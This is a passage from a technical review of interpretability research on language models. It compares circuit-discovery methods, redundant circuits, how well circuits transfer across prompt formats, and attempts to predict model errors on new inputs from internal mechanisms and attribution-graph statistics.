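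The ablations suggest that a small set of recurring neurons may matter much more for one task than for others, unlike the hub neurons of the previous section, which recurred in text of every kind. In Gemma 2 2B, an average task circuit has 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Ablating the addition circuit removes all of the model's accuracy on addition. For the colour and science questions, ablating a task's own circuit removes 55–72% of the accuracy, while ablating another task's circuit removes 26–31%, so the separation between tasks is far from complete.

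Sparse autoencoder features might have combined the advantages of both sizes of node. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, where the features turned out to behave much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition, and the specificity gaps were almost the same. Larger SAEs didn't raise reuse. The main gain was size, because an average feature circuit had 226 features, a tenth of the number of neurons. (The probe-prompting study found more overlap between prompts, but it compared pairs of very similar ones.)

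Li and Subramani conclude that the features that recur across IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Ablating the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less probable. The comparison is uneven, because the second ablation removed at least four times as many features as the first. But if they are right, an observer could use the recurring features to predict that the model is about to name someone, but not to predict which name it will give.

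### One task, two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching) both estimate what would happen if one replaced a node's activation with its activation on the altered prompt. Actually replacing each node in turn would take one run of the model per node. Both methods instead use the product

$$\text{score}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)\cdot g_c$$

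where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the node's activations on the original and altered prompts, and $g_c$ is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the activation. EAP-IG averages this rate over five points on a straight line between the two prompts. RelP computes it with modified rules that, among other things, treat attention patterns as constants, as attribution graphs do.

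These technical details change the result a great deal. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits have an average Jaccard overlap (nodes in both circuits divided by nodes in either) of only 0.23 when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. Someone comparing lists of important nodes could therefore tell more easily which method produced a list than which task it was for. For comparison, two random selections of 10% of the nodes would overlap by about 0.05.

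Part of the disagreement comes from MLP blocks, which dominate EAP-IG's circuits in the Gemma models but make up less of RelP's. RelP also selects more nodes from late layers. But differences in node type can't explain all of the disagreement, because the overlap is even lower, at 0.16, for neurons, which are all the same type.

A third method, ACDC, may do better than either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower algorithm that cuts edges. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the edges it keeps may not connect to each other. This may be less of a problem for Li and Subramani, who select nodes and use them mainly for ablations.

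They also checked whether the way they ablated nodes mattered. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros raised the specificity gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits from 29.4 to 36.1 points, and the gap for heads and MLP blocks only from 0.7 to 1.6. The two methods led to similar conclusions here, but that isn't always the case. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and swapping in activations from another input gave completely different results about which neurons mattered.

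### Many circuits for one behaviour

The two methods find neuron circuits that barely overlap for a given task, yet removing either circuit does about equally severe damage. Perhaps neither method is wrong, and the task depends on more than one set of neurons.

Redundancy can also make several circuits sufficient. If 20 nodes push the answer in the same direction with equal strength, and any five are enough to produce it, there are 15,504 equally good five-node circuits, and two picked at random share 1.25 nodes on average. But if one of the 20 is so strong that the other 19 together can't produce the answer, every working circuit must include it. Circuits should therefore agree more when influence is more concentrated.

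Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of redundancy in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits reproduced a network's output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They discuss whether this is a problem, since one could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour. That would be enough for XOR, because it has only four possible inputs and every perfect circuit gives the same output on all of them. A language model has too many possible inputs to test, so two circuits that perform equally well on the tested inputs might give different outputs on others.

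Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for IOI, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks. After 20 searches on IOI, only 11 edges were in every circuit.

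They take this as evidence against the idea that a task has one special mechanism. But random circuits of this size would share about 46 edges, so even two circuits chosen to be different overlap twice as much as chance predicts. And 20 random circuits would be expected to have no edge common to all of them. The 11 common edges alone get more than 90% of the IOI prompts right, and three of them get 86.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The circuits seem to consist of a very small core plus edges that are easy to swap for others.

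Chen and colleagues then tried to show that the core isn't essential either. Its three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If the edges mattered only as a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing two. The damage must therefore involve other routes that use the same edges, so the chain's good performance in isolation doesn't show that the intact model relies on it. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they couldn't find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they could find one for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, so only a circuit that had to handle both orders needed the core.

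Their test was also easy to pass, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.06 under a similar test, but 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from using an easy test.

### Different edges, same computation

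Two circuits that share few edges may still compute the same thing in the same way. Running each circuit on the other's inputs can test this. Bayat Makou and colleagues did so with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words followed by the start of the same sequence, which it has to continue. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixture.

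The circuits for rarer words were larger, and many edges appeared in only one frequency band's circuit, but those edges helped with words from every band. In the four larger models, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches in the same band also gave different edges, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to the algorithm choosing among interchangeable options. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find separate circuits in those models.

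They recommend repeating a search several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. They also warn that a common shortcut in testing a circuit, keeping all the outgoing edges of its nodes, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Circuits do worse on the same test when the prompts differ in more than word frequency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In some IOI pairs, each circuit failed on the other's variant, which is good evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants. In other pairs only one circuit failed, perhaps because one mechanism includes the other.

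Results from a single prompt can be misleading. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which two circuits, found on different prompts of the same task, had an edge overlap of 0.126. The second circuit worked on the first prompt, but the first circuit made the model prefer the wrong answer on the second prompt.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If this holds generally, a single circuit is least informative about low-confidence answers, which are also the hardest to predict from hubs alone.

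### Rewording the prompt

Small changes in wording seem to have little effect on the circuit found. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text on a scale. In one case, rewording the instruction gave a circuit that shared 74.9% of its edges with the original. Random circuits shared less than 5%, and circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts would have.

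One can ask a model for a capital city with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output describes the task in both cases. They translated each head's output into the words it most strongly promotes. They counted a head as a *lexical task head* if, on at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten words described the task, such as "city" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms.

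On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the same for instructions and examples. This overlap is high, but the definition is generous and the comparison includes only prompts that the model answered correctly. The overlap also depends on which heads are studied. Earlier researchers studied a different set of heads that trigger a task, and found that instructions and examples use mostly separate ones.

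To check what the heads do, Yang and colleagues then recorded the heads' average output on one style of prompt and inserted an amplified version into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't say what to do. The model began to give capitals, and the effect was similar whether the recording came from instructions or examples. Outputs recorded on a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

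The strength of the heads' output also helps predict whether the model will succeed. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. As Yang and colleagues added examples to a prompt, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose along with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. Amplifying the heads made some of the failed prompts succeed. Someone who knew only these heads could therefore reasonably guess which wording will work, provided they can measure the heads' activity while the model runs.

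### Graphs for different concepts

Concepts, like tasks, can have circuits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) builds attribution graphs for concepts using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations. The graphs trace what made the probe's score high rather than what made a word likely.

For truthfulness and reasoning, the two most similar of their four concepts, the graphs in Gemma 2 2B had almost nothing in common, with a Jaccard overlap below 0.07 at every combination of layers. By the last layers, about 460 features per prompt appeared only in the reasoning graph and 250 only in the truthfulness graph, while fewer than about 40 appeared in both. This fits with how specific the feature circuits were in Li and Subramani's study. Some of the difference may come from the texts, since the truthfulness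 data are short statements and the reasoning data are questions.

For a single concept, the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but certain features recurred. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Again, a small core of features seems to stay the same while the rest change.

Even on a single prompt, the important features depend on which output the graph explains. Palit and colleagues built a probe graph and a next-word graph for the same prompts, then ablated the features found in only one graph. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe graph cut the probe's score by 60% and never changed the next word. Removing those found only in the next-word graph always changed the next word and left the score nearly the same. A feature can be a hub for recognising toxic text but irrelevant to the next word, so calling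 it a hub means little unless the output is stated.

### General machinery

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 nodes, and 14 of these are MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Because these nodes are common to all six tasks, finding them in the circuit for a seventh wouldn't help anyone guess how the model does that task.

Li and Subramani reply that reuse may be a strength of the model. Training might favour general operations, such as looking something up earlier in the prompt, that work for many tasks, including new ones. Induction heads, which continue repeated text whatever it is about, are an example. *Beyond Patching* (2026) supports the idea with a different technique, which compares paraphrases of the same prompt and identifies computations that several tasks share.

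Earlier researchers found that, in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for IOI shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a question about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the model solves both tasks in the same way. Li and Subramani point out that the overlap is also high between tasks as different as addition and science questions, so the shared parts may be ones the model can't do without rather than ones that perform a general operation.

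What a general part outputs on a given prompt can be much more informative than the fact that it is active. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' heads, in layer 16, is in the circuits for both naming a capital and naming a product's maker, but it promotes words for "cities" in the first task and words for "companies" in the second.

Li and Subramani did a preliminary analysis of where the three attention heads among the 17 common nodes in Llama-3.2-3B attend, using 16 prompts per task. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which is common for heads that have no role on a given prompt. Another, in layer 15, attends to the digits in addition problems, the "true" and "false" in logical expressions and the names in IOI. It could be a general mechanism for retrieving task-relevant information. They did not examine what information the heads pass on or what the other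 14 common nodes, all MLP blocks, do.

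## Can mechanisms found on known inputs predict behaviour on new ones?

A researcher may find the same head or neuron on many prompts and still not know what the model will do on the next one, partly because several descriptions of a mechanism can fit every input examined so far. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must choose a gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose that in the data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". "Responds to doctors" and "responds to men" describe this neuron equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a female doctor, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by what they predict, and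 a few studies have now tried this.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like "(())", and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "((()". A model could therefore label every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

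Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires only

$$o(n) = c(n),$$

while the nesting rule also requires

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The unfamiliar test strings, such as "())(", satisfied the first condition but not the second, so a model that counts will label them true and one that checks nesting will label them false.

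All the models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their answers on unfamiliar ones varied widely. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every test string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18 labelled unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that doesn't work on the familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these models had kept a circuit from early in training, which they suppressed on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher who examined only familiar strings would have had no reason to think this circuit mattered. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could shift the result by more than 90 percentage points.

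### What the attention patterns predicted

To predict a model's rule from familiar strings alone, Li and colleagues looked at where its heads attend from the final token. They call a position a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t$ separates its attention $a(j)$ to the two kinds of position, so that

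$$a(j) \ge t \ \text{ exactly when } \ o(j) < c(j),$$

or exactly when $o(j) \ge c(j)$. They call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The idea is that a model that only counts has little reason to distinguish them.

One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so finding one is much stronger evidence about how a model will behave than not finding one.

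Li and colleagues compared this with predicting the rule from training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay, which penalises large weights). They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unseen settings |
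|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's settings (depth and weight decay) were the best single predictor when the behaviour of other models with those settings was already known. The attention patterns predicted better only when no such models had been observed. Even with familiar settings, the patterns added information. Among models that shared the same settings but behaved differently, those with a hierarchical head usually followed the nesting rule on more of the unfamiliar strings. The five general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, don't refer to nesting, but they predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. However, fitting them required many other models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known.

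The second experiment used 79 six-layer models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). One that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training data, the first auxiliary was always the main one. Li and colleagues looked for early heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Such a head appeared in 59 models, and 76% of those models used the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences.

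Using the head to predict which rule a model used would be right about 72% of the time. This is only slightly better than always guessing the correct rule, which the published figures imply about 67% of the 79 models used. Training settings couldn't help with the prediction, since all 79 models shared them.

In both experiments, the researchers knew what one kind of head attended to but not how the rest of the model used it. They predicted a general rule rather than individual answers, and they didn't measure how concentrated influence was. An obvious black-box alternative is to give the model the string ")(" and see what it answers. Internal evidence has to be useful when nobody knows which strange inputs to try, but here the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance.

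### A predictive sign needn't be a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket models relied on these attention patterns by ablating them, forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. The result depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the string ends in a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. The unfamiliar strings never end in a violation, because their totals are equal, so on these strings sign-matching heads attend more to the positions that aren't violations.

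Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule. Ablating violation-detecting heads made models follow the rule less often, but ablating sign-matching heads made models follow it more often. So sign-matching heads predicted the rule even though they suppressed it. Li and colleagues compare such findings with the link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use that link even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change their tolerance.

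However, the suppression appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which someone making a prediction wouldn't have seen. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones, which probably explains part of the difference. The experiment still shows that a predictive sign can work against the behaviour it predicts, but it doesn't show that this happened in the heads someone would have used to make the prediction.

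In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads were a sign of the rule but were not needed for it.

The effects of ablations on familiar inputs were also a poor guide to their effects on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a head could look unimportant in every ablation on familiar inputs and still determine the model's answer on a new kind of input.

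Researchers can predict behaviour from signs without knowing its cause, but they first have to learn which signs are reliable. Li and colleagues learned this from hundreds of similar models, and nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier model. Testing a cause in the model itself doesn't require those copies.

### Checking whether a known step took place

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) take a causal mechanism that a model is known to use when it answers correctly, and check whether the model uses it on a new input. If it does, they predict that the answer will be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

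One of their tasks, PriceTag, consists of questions such as "Does the following item cost between $3 and $8? Item: $5." Earlier research had proposed that models solve it with two checks, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.

The first step is to find where the model stores the result of each check. Huang and colleagues search for a small subspace of the residual stream, at a particular layer and token, that holds only this result. They run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt and swap the contents of the subspace:

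$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. They adjust $\Pi$ over 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts until the swaps change the model's answers as the two-check account predicts. In PriceTag, the results turned up in layers 8 to 12, at the token for the item's price.

Researchers then have two ways to judge a new answer. Suppose the new prompt uses a lira sign instead of a dollar sign and asks whether an item costing 5 is between 3 and 8, and the model answers "yes". If the model used the usual mechanism, its checks against the lower and upper bounds must both have come out true.

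*Counterfactual simulation* tests this by moving the results into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. For example, take the question whether an item costing $6 is between $10 and $15. The model correctly says no, because the price fails the lower-bound check. If the researcher inserts the lower-bound result from the lira prompt, the answer should change to yes. The researcher repeats this with $k$ different base prompts and computes

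$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of answers that match the two-check account}}{k}.$$

They test the upper-bound result the same way. A low score suggests that the model's "yes" came from somewhere else, or that the result was too weak to work in another context.

*Value probing* takes less computation. The researcher trains a simple classifier to predict from the subspace whether the result of a check is true or false, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If it outputs "true" with 99% confidence on the lira prompt, the answer is probably right. At 55%, the model may not have carried out the check properly. Unlike ordinary probes for correctness, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

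Counterfactual simulation tests whether the answer follows from the stored results, but not whether those results are right. If the model clearly stored "above the lower bound" for an item that was too cheap, the swaps would still work perfectly and the score would be high. A researcher could catch the error by calculating the true result from the prompt, but would then already know the right answer.

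### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues also used the IOI task from the previous section, RAVEL (naming the country a city is in), the MMLU exam and UnlearnHP. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter. A user then asks which book a passage is from, and an answer counts as wrong if it reveals the source. The mechanisms for PriceTag and IOI were well understood, but those for the other tasks were only partly known. For MMLU, the known part covered how a model selects one of the listed options, but not how it solves a problem in law or algebra.

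AUROC is the probability that a method gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. The table shows how it changed from familiar inputs to altered ones. The ordinary probe is a classifier that reads the last token of the prompt and was trained on right and wrong answers. Confidence is based on the probabilities the model gives to its own output. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, each figure comes from the best of several versions.

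| Task and alteration | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
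| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Ordinary probes were often excellent on familiar inputs but failed on altered ones. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations that Huang and colleagues tried, and its advantage was largest where they knew the mechanism well. On MMLU and the reworded UnlearnHP request, it was only three or four points ahead of confidence. When they made the Harry Potter passages longer, confidence did better, at 0.93 against 0.86. Value probing often did worse than confidence, so knowing the right location isn't always enough to predict behaviour.

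Knowing where the causal variable is can help a probe predict correctness. On IOI with Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.61 on the last token and 0.81 on the known causal variable. On RAVEL with different example cities, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.92. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes do equally well.

The size of the change also matters. In one RAVEL experiment, the example cities in the prompt all came from one country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy barely fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy, so the table may overstate the advantage on milder ones.

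The comparison omits a natural baseline. Counterfactual simulation needs many extra runs of the model, and a researcher could instead use those runs to test whether the model answers paraphrases of the question consistently. If the model says yes to the lira version and no to the dollar version, at least one answer is wrong. It would be useful to know whether internal mechanisms predict errors better than this consistency check.

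Representations that responded well to swaps were generally better at predicting correctness, but some in early layers had strong causal effects and were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Hubs could also be poor predictors if they work equally well whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

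The experiments don't show how concentrated the mechanisms were. The decisive information occupied a small subspace at one token in a few layers, with 256 dimensions for IOI and only four for MMLU. But a direction in the residual stream can involve every coordinate, and nobody measured how much influence the rest of the network had.

### Numerals and number words

A researcher may know where a computation happens without knowing how it works. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the location is enough to predict mistakes. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

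For each problem, they made a second version by swapping plus and minus, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model preferring its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. This doesn't require knowing the right answer to either. The numeric circuit was the 1% of neurons with the highest average estimated contribution on numerals.

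The numeric circuit had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish one and 0.069 with the Italian one. Accuracy was also highest for English and lowest for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, whereas random selections would share 1%. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian one wasn't statistically significant. There were only 13 models, and the correlations could partly reflect general ability, since a better model might both reuse more of its circuit and make fewer mistakes.

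Predictions about individual problems avoid this difficulty because they compare answers from one model. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the numeric circuit's neurons to get the *loading*, roughly the share of the model's preference that these neurons account for. The median correlation between loading and a correct answer was 0.38 for English, 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. Low loading almost always meant a wrong answer, while high loading made a right answer more likely but far from certain. Loading therefore predicts failure better than success, presumably because a model can use the usual neurons and still make a mistake elsewhere.

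They confirmed with actual activation patching that these neurons mattered more on problems the models got right. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit didn't beat the best black-box predictor, the entropy of the model's output (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens). In English, loading explained 11.0% of the variance in correctness and entropy explained 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. Loading still added some information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as two probes trained on numeric problems.

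The circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from 1,600 correctly answered numeric problems predicted accuracy on problems written in words, but one from 400 incorrectly answered numeric problems didn't. The smaller sample may also have made the second circuit noisier. When de Varda and colleagues used samples with 80% correct answers in each format, every format's circuit predicted accuracy in all the other formats, so the circuit doesn't have to come from numeric problems.

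A small group of top-ranked neurons may be the most useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared circuits for arithmetic written as symbols, computer code and word problems. As the circuits grew, the overlap among all three rose to a peak and then fell, because lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. This suggests that the three formats share a small core of neurons, but it doesn't show how much of the answer that core determines.

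### A competition to detect fragile reasoning

The studies so far used fairly simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much harder test based on olympiad mathematics. A participant's system receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change to the problem, and has to predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. For example, a geometry problem may give the three side lengths of a triangle, and the change may be to those lengths. A small program that follows the reasoning of the solution can then calculate the new answer. The organisers use these programs to generate variants and see which models fail on most of them, leaving out unclear cases.

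They planned to use 180 problems, 30 of them in a private test set, and at least eight of the best models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems. Eight models and 30 private problems give about 240 test cases. If these were independent, a score near 65% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between teams won't mean much.

Participants could win without understanding any mechanism or using interpretability at all, because they may use weights, activations, output probabilities or other black-box statistics. In a preliminary test on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The two results varied by 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so the difference between them is uncertain.

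A black-box method's accuracy also depends on how it turns the model's scores into answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that said "yes" to every question in a test of validity, and so was no better than chance. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when "yes" was correct. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without access to the model's internals. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, but the challenge scores accuracy, so a badly chosen threshold could make a good black-box method look useless.

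The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. No results seem to have come out by early December.

### Does concentration make prediction easier?

None of these studies varied how concentrated influence was within a network while measuring how well someone could predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, though two of the available results come fairly close. Later sections cover predicting errors from condensed circuits and from graph statistics.

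In the arithmetic study by de Varda and colleagues, loading measures how much of the model's preference the known 1% of neurons carry. They found that the model was more accurate on problems with high loading. But their figures show that its correctness was harder to predict on these problems than on those with low loading, where nearly every answer was wrong. A low loading also doesn't show that influence was spread out, since it could have been concentrated in other neurons.

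The other is *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave a small model, Pythia-410M, long sequences containing different numbers of the letters B and C, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. Then they searched for a small set of attention heads responsible for the shift. How concentrated the effect was depended on the order of the letters. Ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect when all the Bs came first, but ablating 12 heads removed only 66% when all the Cs came first.

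They also tested the same heads on pairs of counts that they hadn't used in the search. Ablating the single head removed 83% of the effect, and ablating the 12 heads removed 61%. Both sets kept a little over 90% of the influence they had on the original pairs, as did the sets of three and about seven heads for two other orderings. Effects concentrated in fewer heads were easier to locate, but the heads' influence carried over about equally well in all four cases.

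This test covered one model and four orderings, and the new counts were similar to the old ones. Heads chosen for one ordering sometimes had the wrong effect on another. In a more natural task, the model had to say which of two claims more reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The chosen heads therefore mattered on the new task, but knowing that a head will matter is not enough to predict the model's answer.

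A direct test would need networks that perform the same task equally well but differ in concentration. A researcher would study the same number of nodes in each network, then predict its answers to new kinds of questions. These predictions would be compared with those of someone who had seen only the network's past answers.

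## Can the shape of a computation graph predict errors?

The predictions in the previous section required some knowledge of what part of a model does or where in the model it happens. One could instead ignore what the nodes mean and use only a graph's statistics, such as how many nodes it has and how evenly influence is spread among them. If the graphs for wrong answers differ in shape from those for right answers, these statistics might reveal errors even in a network that nobody understands.

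### Checking a solution step by step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of a computation graph can predict errors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. The model wrote step-by-step solutions to three kinds of problem: logical expressions built from "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct, and for the first two kinds, a program's verdict also had to match. The researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a sound calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step counts as correct.

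They then processed each step as follows:

1. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, one per layer, and built an attribution graph for the last token of the step.
2. They pruned the graph to the nodes and edges that hold about 80% of the influence on the output.
3. They summarised the graph in three groups of statistics. *Global* statistics include the number of nodes left after pruning and the model's confidence in its next token. *Node* statistics include the average influence of nodes, the average and maximum activation of features, and the number of active features in each layer. *Topological* statistics include density, path lengths and two measures of hubs, degree and betweenness.
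4. They trained a classifier on labelled steps to estimate from these statistics whether a new step was wrong.

The table gives each method's AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones. The best of ten alternatives was always a measure of the model's confidence in its output.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best alternative | Graph from before the step | Graph from after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
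| Logic | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

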